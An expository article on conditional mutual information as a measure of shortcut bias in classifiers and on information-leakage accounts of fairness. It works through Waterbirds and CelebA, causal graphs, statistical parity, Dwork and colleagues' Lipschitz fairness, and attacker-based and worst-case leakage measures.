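# Conditional mutual information as a measure of shortcut bias, and its relation to information-leakage accounts of fairness

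## Shortcuts, information and causal graphs: the background

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature of the data that correlates with the right answer during training but should not decide it. For example, waterbirds mostly appear in photographs with water behind them and landbirds with land behind them, so a classifier trained to separate the two can do well by checking the background and ignoring the bird. It then fails on a duck in a forest. One way to measure how far a trained model relies on the background is to ask how much someone who already knows the kind of bird could learn about the background from the model's output or internal features. Making this question precise requires information theory to define the amount learned and causal graphs to describe why bird and background are correlated.

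Average accuracy is a poor way to detect a shortcut, because the shortcut gives the right answer on most of the data. Suppose 95 percent of the waterbirds in a collection stand in front of water and 95 percent of the landbirds in front of land. A rule that uses only the background then scores 95 percent, but it misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. A test set from the same source would not expose the problem, since the shortcut works there too.

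The pixels alone don't determine whether the background is the wrong feature to use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, treats a correlation as spurious when it links the target to an input feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. If the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the distraction. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (ducks do live near water) from those created by data collection, as when all the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature and none of the landbird pictures do.

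The standard early example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists shortcut learning, group robustness and simplicity bias among the names under which researchers have studied the same behaviour in models.

The label $Y$ is the true answer that the model should predict, and $Z$ is the shortcut variable, here the background. The model turns an input $X$ into features $F$, an internal representation that usually consists of hundreds of numbers, and computes its prediction $\hat{Y}$ from them. When $Z$ is a protected attribute such as a person's sex, it is called a sensitive variable.

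### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

Two image datasets recur in this literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the first, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, they put 95 percent of each type on the matching background, which left only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 pictures. In the test set, they split each type evenly between the two backgrounds, so bird type and background are independent.

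CelebA is a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each annotated with 40 attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and sex as the shortcut variable. Of the 162,770 training photographs, 1,387 show blond men. The association between hair colour and sex was already in the photographs, so its causes are less clear than in a dataset where researchers create the association by editing images.

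Each pair of label and shortcut values defines a group, which makes four groups in either dataset. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group comes out worst:

$$\min_{y,z}\; P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y,\, Z=z)$$

The background-only rule above has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in the usual way, by minimising average error on the training set. The model reached 97.3 percent average accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0 percent in the worst group. On CelebA it reached 94.8 and 41.1 percent. (The Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the skewed training set, so it reflects accuracy on test pictures with the same mix of groups.) Such a gap can go unnoticed in the average because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 percent of the training mix, so getting 40 percent of them wrong lowers the average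 by less than half a point.

Both networks had classified at least 99.9 percent of the training pictures correctly in every group, including the rare ones, but they failed to generalise to new pictures of the rare kind. When the researchers stopped training on Waterbirds after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8 percent but worst-group accuracy was 6.7 percent, not far from what the background-only rule would give.

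The gap between average and worst-group accuracy depends on the label as well as on the images. In *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, which named the conditional measure Cobias, Seo, Lee and Han (2022) trained CelebA classifiers for several attributes, always with sex as the shortcut variable. With ordinary training, accuracy for hair colour was 95.1 percent on average but 53.2 percent in the worst group. For smiling, it was 92.5 percent on average and 88.6 percent in the worst group.

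Researchers still use both datasets, with some corrections. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. It also shows a limit of worst-group accuracy, which is still an average within a group. When the experimenters changed the mix of species in the smallest group, worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7 percent for a competing training method that had slightly outperformed the paper's own method on the original data.

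### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable $A$ measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(A)=\sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{1}{p(a)}$$

Entropy is the average surprise, $\log 1/p(a)$, with each value weighted by how often it occurs. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. One nat is about 1.443 bits, so values reported in different units need to be converted before comparing them across papers.

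Conditional entropy, $H(A|B)$, is the uncertainty about $A$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $B$. To compute it, take the entropy of $A$ separately for each value of $B$ and average the results, weighting by $p(b)$. Mutual information is the difference that knowing $B$ makes:

$$I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A|B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The right-hand form compares how often $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would if they were independent. It is symmetric, so $B$ provides as much information about $A$ as $A$ does about $B$. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. An ordinary correlation coefficient, by contrast, can be zero for variables that depend on each other in a non-linear way. Mutual information also works when one variable is a category and the other is a long vector of features.

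Conditional mutual information is the same quantity computed with a third variable held fixed:

$$I(A;B|C)=\sum_c p(c)\,I(A;B|C=c)=H(A|C)-H(A|B,C)$$

The conditional mutual information of $A$ and $B$ given $C$ is the average of their mutual information within each group of data that shares a value of $C$, weighted by group size. It is zero exactly when $A$ and $B$ are independent within every group. As with average accuracy, rare values of $C$ have little weight in the result.

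The chain rule connects the conditional and unconditional quantities:

$$I(A;B,C)=I(A;C)+I(A;B|C)$$

The information that $B$ and $C$ jointly give about $A$ is what $C$ gives alone plus what $B$ adds once $C$ is known: $I(A;B,C)=I(A;C)+I(A;B|C)$. The left side equals $H(A)-H(A|B,C)$, and subtracting and adding $H(A|C)$ gives the two terms on the right. Rearranging gives $I(A;B|C)=I(A;B,C)-I(A;C)$, which expresses conditional mutual information as a difference of two unconditional mutual informations.

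Conditioning on a variable can increase mutual information as well as reduce it, so $I(A;B|C)$ can be larger than $I(A;B)$. For example, let $A$ and $B$ be independent tosses of a fair coin, and let $C$ record whether they match. Because the tosses are independent, $I(A;B)=0$. But $A$ and $C$ together determine $B$, so $I(A;B|C)$ is one bit.

By the data-processing inequality, if $C$ depends on $A$ only through $B$, then $I(A;C)\le I(A;B)$. Processing $B$ can lose information about $A$ but cannot add any. A model computes its prediction from its features, so the prediction cannot contain more information about the background than the features do.

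### A running example with a 90 percent shortcut

A small artificial case makes it possible to check these quantities by hand. Let the label and the shortcut variable both be fair binary variables that agree 90 percent of the time. In bird terms:

| | Water background ($Z=1$) | Land background ($Z=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird ($Y=1$) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Landbird ($Y=0$) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each background has probability one half, so $H(Z)=1$ bit. For someone who knows that the bird is a waterbird, the background is water with probability 0.9 and land with probability 0.1, and the remaining uncertainty is

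$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}+0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}=0.9\times 0.152+0.1\times 3.322=0.469 \text{ bits.}$$

Landbirds give the same figure with the backgrounds swapped, so the average over both labels is $H(Z|Y)=0.469$ bits. The mutual information is what the label has taken away:

$$I(Y;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z|Y)=1-0.469=0.531 \text{ bits,}$$

or 0.368 nats. The other formula gives the same answer: $0.9\log_2(0.45/0.25)+0.1\log_2(0.05/0.25)=0.763-0.232=0.531$.

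When the label and background agree 90 percent of the time, the label removes only a little more than half of the uncertainty about the background. Most of the remaining 0.469 bits comes from the exceptions, which are rare but surprising when they occur. A model's output, computed from the picture, can therefore reveal at most 0.469 bits about the background beyond what the label reveals. A stronger shortcut lowers this limit, which is 0.286 bits at the 95 percent agreement of the Waterbirds training set. On the Waterbirds test set, where bird and background are independent, $I(Y;Z)$ is zero and the limit is one full bit. A network with fixed weights can therefore score differently on the two sets.

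### Causal graphs

The table above doesn't show why bird and background agree, and quite different mechanisms could produce the same numbers. Someone might choose the bird by tossing a coin and then pick the matching background nine times out of ten, much as in Waterbirds. Or the location of a photo shoot might determine both bird and background, except that each independently departs from it 5.3 percent of the time. Or bird and background might be independent, and a curator might keep every matching picture but only one in nine of the mismatched ones. All three mechanisms give 0.531 bits of mutual information, but they differ in how conditioning on other variables changes the dependence between bird and background. Causal graphs are used to track these differences.

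A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no directed loops. A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. Whether association travels along a path depends on the variables between its endpoints. The arrows at each of these variables can be arranged in three ways.

In a chain $A\to B\to C$, association passes from $A$ to $C$ unless one conditions on $B$. The background $Z$ influences the picture $X$, which determines the features $F$, giving the chain $Z\to X\to F$. The features and background are therefore associated, but conditioning on $X$ blocks the path, so the background adds no information about the features once the exact picture is known.

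A common cause, or confounder, $A\leftarrow C\to B$, behaves the same way. In the photo-shoot version of the example, conditioning on the location reduces the information shared by bird and background from 0.531 bits to zero. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives another confounder for the same birds, their physical characteristics, which may determine both where a bird lives and whether it counts as a waterbird.

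In a collider, $A\to C\leftarrow B$, by contrast, the path is blocked unless one conditions on $C$. The curator's decision to keep a picture is a collider, since it depends on both bird and background. The bird and background share no information in the full stock of pictures, but they share 0.531 bits among the kept ones. The matching coins have the same structure. A photograph is also a collider, since the bird and the background are among its causes.

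The textbook chapter *Directed Acyclic Graphs* gives the general rule that conditioning on a set of variables $S$ blocks a path if the path contains a chain or common cause whose middle variable is in $S$, or a collider where neither the collider nor any of its downstream effects is in $S$. If $S$ blocks every path between $A$ and $B$, then $A$ and $B$ are independent given $S$, and $I(A;B|S)=0$. The reverse does not always hold, because the associations along two open paths can cancel.

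A backdoor path from $A$ to $B$ begins with an arrow *into* $A$. Any association it carries is not an effect of $A$, so measuring the effect of $A$ on $B$ requires blocking it while leaving the directed path from $A$ to $B$ open. In the graph that Seo and colleagues draw for shortcut learning, the background $Z$ affects the features $F$ along the directed path $Z\to X\to F$, while a shared context $C$ creates a backdoor path through the bird $Y$, $Z\leftarrow C\to Y\to X\to F$.

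Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2024), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, describe how adding a variable to a regression can make the estimated coefficient differ from the effect it should represent. This can happen when the added variable is a collider. It can also happen when the variable lies on the directed path from cause to outcome, because conditioning on it blocks part of the effect under study.

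## Fairness as revealing nothing about group membership

When the shortcut variable $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex or race, one possible requirement is that the model's output $\hat{Y}$ reveal nothing about it. Someone who learned only the model's decision about a person would then know no more about the person's group than before. This requirement is $I(\hat{Y};Z)=0$, where $I(\hat{Y};Z)$ is the marginal leakage, the information the output carries about $Z$ when nothing else is known.

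Seo and colleagues start from this idea, before they condition on the label. They justify measuring $I(F;Z)$ from what they call the viewpoint of information leakage, which they credit to *Fairness Through Awareness* by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), which appeared at a conference in 2012. The paper contains a proposition close to this idea, but does not use mutual information and defines fairness differently.

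### Similar people, similar outcomes

Dwork and colleagues use online advertising as their main example. An advertising network collects browsing histories and sorts people into categories, and a vendor such as a credit card company decides which offer each category sees. The vendor might use the categories to steer minorities towards worse credit. Dwork and colleagues assume the vendor can't be trusted, so they put the fairness requirement on the sorting step.

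They describe the sorting as a randomised map $M$ that gives each person $x$ a probability distribution $M(x)$ over outcomes. The map is fair if every pair of people satisfies

$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y).$$

Here $d$ measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and $D$ measures how different their distributions of outcomes are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. One choice for $D$ is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes:

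$$D_{tv}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|$$

If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 60 percent chance of seeing the better card, the other must have a chance between 50 and 70 percent. The second choice, $D_\infty$, is the largest absolute value of $\log(P(a)/Q(a))$ over all outcomes $a$. A linear program finds the assignment that suits the vendor best within these limits. The metric $d$ has to come from outside, for example from a regulator, and the paper acknowledges that justifying it is among the hardest parts of the proposal.

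The same condition, applied to databases instead of people, gives differential privacy, a standard definition of privacy for statistical databases. If the distance between two databases is $\epsilon$ times the number of records by which they differ, and $D_\infty$ measures the difference between answers, then adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) compares the two definitions using a table of data, where differential privacy constrains what happens across the rows (people) and fairness constrains what happens across the columns (attributes).

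A map can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still reveal a good deal about group membership. In one example from Dwork and colleagues, a group $S$ makes up 10 percent of the population, and the metric splits everyone into two distant clusters by something like credit score. The lower cluster holds 90 percent of $S$ and an equal number of other people. If the upper cluster sees a good loan offer and the lower cluster a worse one, a person who sees the worse offer belongs to $S$ with probability one half, and a person who sees the good offer with probability about 1.2 percent. Knowing which offer a person sees removes 0.21 of the 0.469 bits of uncertainty about membership. A hostile vendor could replace the worse offer with an insulting one and drive away 90 percent of $S$ while losing only 10 percent of everyone else.

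The Earthmover distance between two groups is the least average distance one would have to move the members of one group to make it match the other. Dwork and colleagues prove that this distance equals the largest gap a fair map can create between the groups, provided that total variation measures differences in outcomes and distances between people are at most 1. So treating similar people similarly prevents outcomes from revealing group membership only when the groups were already similar.

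### Statistical parity

The part of the paper that does resemble a leakage account concerns statistical parity. A map satisfies statistical parity between groups $S$ and $T$ up to bias $\epsilon$ if the total variation between their average distributions of outcomes is at most $\epsilon$. Proposition 3.1 of the paper draws two consequences for any set of outcomes $O$:

$$|P(O|S)-P(O|T)|\le\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad |P(S|O)-P(T|O)|\le\epsilon$$

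The first inequality restates the definition. The second reverses the conditioning, from the probability of an outcome given the group to the probability of a group given the outcome. Dwork and colleagues explain it as meaning that someone's outcome does not help an observer tell which of the two groups the person belongs to. This is exactly true when $\epsilon=0$, because the outcome is then independent of the group, or equivalently $I(\hat{Y};Z)=0$.

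They want this property because ignoring a protected attribute doesn't remove it from the data. Other attributes can carry the same information, and Dwork and colleagues call these redundant encodings. Deleting the field for sex from a social media profile does little if years of browsing history show it anyway. In *Fairness through Awareness*, a talk about the paper, Hardt gave the example of a men's lifestyle website whose visitors are male with 90 percent probability. If half of all users are men, one visit lowers the uncertainty about the visitor's sex from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) reports that cues to gender are also pervasive in image datasets, so methods that try to delete them may work less well than their designers hope.

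Parity makes the outcome independent of the group, even when other features redundantly encode group membership. By the data-processing inequality, anything a vendor computes from the outcome alone is also independent of the group. Dwork and colleagues nevertheless call parity insufficient as a notion of fairness and give three examples.

In their first example, the most talented members of $S$ go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population the reverse is true. An organisation that doesn't know the culture of $S$ looks for talent by selecting for economics. It may choose the same proportion of each group but select the wrong members of $S$. In their second example, which they call a self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm interviews members of $S$ at the same rate as others but deliberately picks unqualified ones, so that their failure seems to justify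 later discrimination. The marginal leakage of the selection is zero in both cases, so measuring it cannot detect the problem.

In the third example, an advertiser shows an advertisement to the same share of each group, but picks members of $S$ who are likely to want the product and members of the other group who are not. Whether a person sees the advertisement then reveals nothing about their group membership, but whether they click on it does. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out because a click depends on the person as well as on the advertisement.

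Parity can also conflict with the Lipschitz condition. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, study the most accurate way to adjust a model's predictions to satisfy parity. They find that, under mild assumptions, this adjustment breaks the Lipschitz condition unless the predictions already satisfied parity. The adjustment has to move the groups' scores in different directions, so two people with the same original score can end up with different outcomes because of their group. A constant prediction satisfies both conditions, but it is useless. Xu and Strohmer read the "awareness" in Dwork and colleagues' title as a recommendation to use group membership to correct unfairness, which is different from recommending that it be hidden.

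### How well parity hides a sensitive attribute

Near the end of their paper, Dwork and colleagues ask whether fairness hides information from an advertiser. For parity, they answer mostly no, based on the example that parity for people with HIV does not carry over to the subset who have AIDS.

To use invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 have HIV, and 50 of those have AIDS. The map assigns outcome $B$ to all 50 people with AIDS and to 5 percent of the 99,000 HIV-negative people, which is 4,950. Of the 5,000 people with outcome $B$, 1 percent are HIV-positive, the same rate as in the whole population, so parity for HIV holds exactly and the outcome carries zero bits of information about HIV status.

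But the outcome carries information about who has AIDS. Everyone with AIDS has outcome $B$, and 1 percent of people with outcome $B$ have AIDS, twenty times the population rate. Knowing the outcome removes about a third of the uncertainty about who has AIDS. By refusing to deal with anyone who has outcome $B$, an advertiser can shut out everyone with AIDS while losing 5 percent of its HIV-negative customers.

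The same thing can happen with any sensitive variable that lumps different people together. If $Z$ records HIV status and a finer variable $W$ also records AIDS, then $I(\hat{Y};Z)\le I(\hat{Y};W)$, and the left side can be zero when the right side is positive. Suppose an advertiser wants to reach people with AIDS. A map that satisfies parity for HIV and serves this advertiser well will make its errors on HIV-positive people who do not have AIDS. Dwork and colleagues, who describe this case, conclude that parity is a poor way to conceal sensitive attributes from advertisers, and they leave open whether the Lipschitz condition with a suitable metric would do better.

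"Information leakage (Dwork et al. 2012)" is therefore a reasonable label for perfect parity as Proposition 3.1 describes it, but a poor one for the paper's theory of fairness. Two of its authors later separated the ideas. Hardt said in his talk that privacy is meant to prevent sensitive information from being "leaked", and fairness to prevent it from being "abused". Dwork and Mulligan (2013) argue in *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair* that privacy controls can make discrimination harder to find. Their example is a shop that offers discounts to customers who buy free weights and men's shirts. Nobody can check whether the discounts go mostly to men without knowing which customers are men.

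### From parity to bits

Although Dwork and colleagues did not use mutual information, one can convert their measure of parity into it, at least approximately. Take two groups of equal size, with outcome distributions $P$ and $Q$, and let $m=(P+Q)/2$ be the distribution for everyone together. The marginal leakage is then

$$I(\hat{Y};Z)=\tfrac12 KL(P\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 KL(Q\,\|\,m),$$

where $KL(P\,\|\,m)=\sum_a P(a)\log(P(a)/m(a))$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, puts this divergence at no less than $2D_{tv}(P,m)^2$ in nats. Since $m$ lies halfway between $P$ and $Q$, $D_{tv}(P,m)$ is half of $D_{tv}(P,Q)$, and the same goes for $Q$. Substituting gives $I(\hat{Y};Z)\ge\tfrac12 D_{tv}(P,Q)^2$, or

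$$D_{tv}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{2\,I(\hat{Y};Z)}.$$

A leakage of 0.005 nats thus guarantees a parity gap of at most 10 percentage points.

The parity gap also limits the leakage. If the gap is $\epsilon$, we can describe each group's outcomes as coming from a shared distribution with probability $1-\epsilon$ and from the group's own distribution with probability $\epsilon$. Outcomes from the shared distribution reveal nothing about membership, and the others reveal at most one bit, so the leakage is at most $\epsilon$ bits. For equal groups, a small parity gap therefore implies a small leakage, and vice versa.

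The guarantee weakens when one group is small. If a fraction $\pi$ of people belong to $S$, the same argument gives $D_{tv}\le\sqrt{I/(2\pi(1-\pi))}$. With 0.005 nats of leakage, the permitted gap is 10 percentage points for equal groups, about 17 for a 10 percent minority and about 50 for a 1 percent minority. Leakage is an average over the population, and a small minority contributes little to it, so a model can treat that minority very differently without leaking much.

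### Average leakage and worst-case leakage

Rare outcomes cause a similar difficulty. Suppose $S$ and $T$ are equally large, and some outcome goes to 1 percent of $S$ and to nobody in $T$. The parity gap is 0.01 and the marginal leakage is about 0.005 bits, even though anyone who receives the outcome must belong to $S$. The leakage is small because only one person in 200 receives the outcome, and for everyone else the probability of belonging to $S$ falls only from 50 to 49.7 percent.

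This case contradicts the second part of Proposition 3.1, which Dwork and colleagues state without proof. Given the rare outcome, the probability of $S$ is 1 and the probability of $T$ is 0, so the difference is 1, whereas the proposition limits it to 0.01. Bayes' rule shows what went wrong. For groups of equal size,

$$P(S|O)-P(T|O)=\frac{P(O|S)-P(O|T)}{P(O|S)+P(O|T)}.$$

The numerator is at most $\epsilon$ in absolute value, but the denominator is twice the overall probability of $O$. The stated bound therefore holds when at least half the population gets an outcome in $O$, but it can fail badly when $O$ is rare. When the groups differ in size, it fails even under perfect parity. If $S$ is 10 percent of the population, an outcome that reveals nothing leaves the probabilities at 10 and 90 percent, a difference of 0.8. The verbal explanation of perfect parity is still correct, because the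 outcome doesn't change an observer's beliefs about group membership.

The second of the paper's distances, $D_\infty$, gives a simple repair for equal groups. If $D_\infty$ between the two groups is at most $\epsilon$, then the ratio of $P(O|S)$ to $P(O|T)$ lies between $e^{-\epsilon}$ and $e^{\epsilon}$ for every set of outcomes, and the difference on the left above is at most $\epsilon/2$. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proposes a requirement of this kind, called differential fairness, and presents it as protecting the privacy of people's protected attributes. In the rare-outcome case the ratio is infinite, so no finite $\epsilon$ satisfies the requirement.

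Security researchers have discussed the same weakness of mutual information. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that mutual information measures the average number of bits a system leaks, which suits communication over many uses of a channel but not an adversary who sees a single output. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) develops an alternative, maximal leakage, based on how much an output improves an adversary's chance of guessing a secret. Keeping maximal leakage small is a stricter requirement than keeping mutual information small, but maximal leakage still averages over outputs. The rare outcome above raises the overall chance of guessing someone's group only from 50 to 50.5 percent, so maximal leakage is 0.014 bits.

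Pointwise maximal leakage measures leakage for one output at a time. *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) defines it for an output $y$ as the logarithm of the largest ratio $P(y|x)/P(y)$ over all values $x$ of the secret. For the rare outcome, the ratio is $0.01/0.005=2$, so the leakage is one bit. The table compares this case with one in which a model approves 54.2 percent of $S$ and 45.8 percent of $T$. The mutual information is the same in the second case, but it is spread evenly over everybody.

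| | Approval for 54.2% of $S$, 45.8% of $T$ | Rare outcome for 1% of $S$, none of $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.005 bits | 0.005 bits |
| Parity gap | 8.4 points | 1 point |
| Highest probability of $S$ after one outcome | 54.2% | 100% |
| Maximal leakage | 0.12 bits | 0.014 bits |
| Largest pointwise maximal leakage | 0.12 bits | 1 bit |
| Smallest $\epsilon$ for differential fairness | 0.17 | none |

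The first column is worse if the concern is unequal treatment of the two groups as a whole, and the parity gap reflects this. But the second is far worse if the concern is the exposure of individuals, which neither mutual information nor the parity gap reveals.

Worst-case measures are hard to estimate because they depend on the rarest events. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that when groups combine several attributes, the data can be too sparse to estimate the ratios in differential fairness from counts. If a small group happens to contain nobody with some outcome, the estimated ratio is infinite even if the true ratio is modest. Mutual information is less affected because it is an average that gives rare events little weight, which is also why it overlooks rare exposures.

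### Hiding the group in a representation

Dwork and colleagues applied fairness to the categories a vendor receives, before the vendor makes its own decisions. Zemel and colleagues, including Dwork, turned this division of labour into a learning method. An impartial party transforms the data into a representation that keeps as much information as possible except group membership, and vendors then build whatever classifiers they like from it.

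Their representation assigns each person at random to one of several prototypes, which are points in the same space as the data, with nearer prototypes more likely. Training adjusts the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three losses. One penalises poor reconstruction of the original data and another penalises wrong predictions of the label. The third enforces parity over prototypes:

$$L_z=\sum_k |P(k|S)-P(k|T)|$$

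$L_z$ is twice the total variation distance between the groups' distributions over prototypes. Zemel and colleagues argue that when $L_z$ is small, learning someone's prototype barely changes the probability that the person belongs to the protected group, so the mutual information between prototype and group is small.

The conclusion holds, but the step before it has the same gap as Proposition 3.1. A prototype that is assigned 1 percent of one group and nobody from another group of equal size adds only 0.01 to $L_z$, yet it fully reveals the group of everyone assigned to it. The mutual information is still small because, by the earlier bound for equal groups, it cannot exceed $L_z/2$ bits.

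This paper supports the leakage reading much better than its predecessor. Its stated aim is to obfuscate information about the protected group. Hardt summarised its objective as maximising the information the representation shares with the label and the data, minus what it shares with the group. Mutual information entered fairness research separately. Zemel and colleagues credit Kamishima and colleagues with using it in 2011 to measure a classifier's prejudice and penalise that prejudice during training.

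### Measuring leakage with an attacker

Another way to find out whether data reveals group membership is to train a classifier to predict it. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) uses this to test for disparate impact, the US legal term for when a selection process appears neutral but produces widely different outcomes for different groups. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a warning sign is that the minority's selection rate is no more than 80 percent of the majority's.

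In Feldman and colleagues' set-up, Alice makes hiring decisions with an algorithm that Bob cannot see. Bob has the applicants' data and tries to predict the protected attribute from the other attributes. If he can't, then no algorithm that uses those attributes can treat the groups very differently. Bob's score is his balanced error rate, the average of his error rates on the two groups. Blind guessing gives one half, whatever the sizes of the groups. The lowest possible balanced error rate equals $\tfrac12(1-D_{tv})$, where $D_{tv}$ is the total variation between the two groups' data, so Bob's test is another way to measure parity.

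To link this to the 80 percent rule, let Bob guess that everyone Alice selects is from the majority and everyone she rejects is from the minority. If she selects a fraction $\beta$ of the minority and exactly $\beta/0.8=1.25\beta$ of the majority, his balanced error rate is

$$\frac{\beta+(1-1.25\beta)}{2}=\frac12-\frac{\beta}{8}.$$

When Alice selects 40 percent of the minority and 50 percent of the majority, Bob's balanced error rate is 45 percent. When she selects 1 percent and 1.25 percent, it is 49.9 percent, which Bob could hardly distinguish from chance. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes uninformative as $\beta$ approaches zero, and that a company might exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants without hiring them, which lowers $\beta$. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves more generally that disparate impact of any severity is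 possible with a balanced error rate near one half. The disparate impact rule compares selection rates by their ratio, while the error rate depends on their difference, so when selection is rare, the error rate can be close to one half even if the ratio is far from one.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, apply an attacker to image recognition. They take the term leakage from Elazar and Goldberg's earlier work on text, which is a different origin from the one Seo and colleagues give. Dataset leakage is the accuracy with which an attacker can predict a person's gender from an image's true labels, and model leakage is the accuracy with which it can do so from a model's outputs. The attackers are small neural networks trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women, so chance accuracy is 50 percent.

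When some objects or activities appear more often with one sex, the labels carry information about gender, and so will an accurate model's predictions. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the model with an equally accurate hypothetical one that errs only at random, which they simulate by flipping true labels. They use "bias amplification" to mean any leakage beyond this baseline. The comparison is an early attempt to separate leakage due to the model from leakage due to the task.

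They used two datasets: COCO, where the model names objects, and imSitu, where it names activities. They also trained models on balanced subsets, in which they tried to make each label occur equally often with men and women.

| Data | Gender from true labels | Gender from random-error baseline | Gender from model outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
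| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing removed most of the leakage from the labels, but amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that models rely on unlabelled things in the pictures. If children appear more often with women, and also in cooking scenes, a model can associate children with cooking and then predict cooking more often for women, even when equal numbers of men and women cook in the training data.

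The attacker on the model uses the model's continuous scores for every category, while the attacker on the dataset uses only yes-or-no labels. Scores can carry more detail than labels, which may account for part of the model's higher leakage. On balanced imSitu, the attacker on the model has 74.8 percent accuracy on equal groups, which implies at least 0.19 bits of information about gender. The attacker on the dataset has 54.0 percent, which implies at least 0.005 bits. A better attacker might find more in either case.

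### A guarantee for every later decision

One attacker's failure to recover the protected attribute from a representation proves little, because another attacker might succeed. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker, which is that the mutual information between a representation and the protected attribute limits the parity gap of any decision based on the representation alone.

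For equal groups the result follows from the data-processing inequality and the earlier bound on the parity gap:

$$\tfrac12\,\text{gap}^2\;\le\; I(\hat{Y};Z)\;\le\; I(F;Z)$$

A vendor who receives features with 0.005 nats of information about the group therefore cannot produce a gap above 10 points, even deliberately. Gupta and colleagues' proof uses the sum of absolute differences between the groups' distributions, although half that sum would suffice. Their bound on the gap is therefore about twice as loose, and guaranteeing the same 10-point limit requires keeping the information to roughly 0.00125 nats. On census data, with sex as the protected attribute, the information they estimated was always above the minimum that their theorem requires for the observed gap.

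The guarantee requires an upper bound on $I(F;Z)$, but an attacker trained to predict the group from the representation gives only a lower bound. Gupta and colleagues found that this kind of test could pass unfair representations as fair. The guarantee also covers only parity, not separation, which compares the groups within each value of the label.

### Recent work on privacy and fairness

Some recent work treats privacy and parity as one mathematical problem. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) studies how to compress data into a representation that is useful for a task but has at most $\epsilon$ mutual information with a sensitive variable. The paper calls this limit bounded statistical parity or bounded privacy leakage, depending on the application. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*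 (2025) replaces the limit on mutual information with a pointwise one, partly because the usual definition of approximate parity compares the groups' conditional distributions directly. The pointwise limit addresses the problem with averages described above.

Other researchers use privacy techniques to improve fairness. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025) add noise to the sensitive attribute before training in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*. In the simplest such scheme, each person reports their true group with probability $e^\epsilon/(e^\epsilon+1)$ and the other group otherwise. With $\epsilon=1$, that probability is 73 percent, and for groups of equal size, the difference in label rates between the recorded groups shrinks to 46 percent of its original size. The difference between the actual groups stays the same, since the noise changes only the record of group membership.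 Ghoukasian and Asoodeh design better noise than this and prove that, for classifiers with the best available trade-off between accuracy and discrimination, less unfairness in the data leads to less unfairness in the classifications.

Privacy and fairness can also conflict. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh review evidence that differential privacy with a trusted central curator can worsen unfairness, for example by lowering accuracy more for some groups than for others. Conversely, *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports that training a model for equal error rates across groups can make it memorise examples from under-represented groups. An adversary can then tell more easily whether a particular person from such a group was in the training data. The paper also calls this information leakage, but it concerns membership in a dataset, and a model could leak a lot in this sense even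 if its predictions satisfied parity perfectly.

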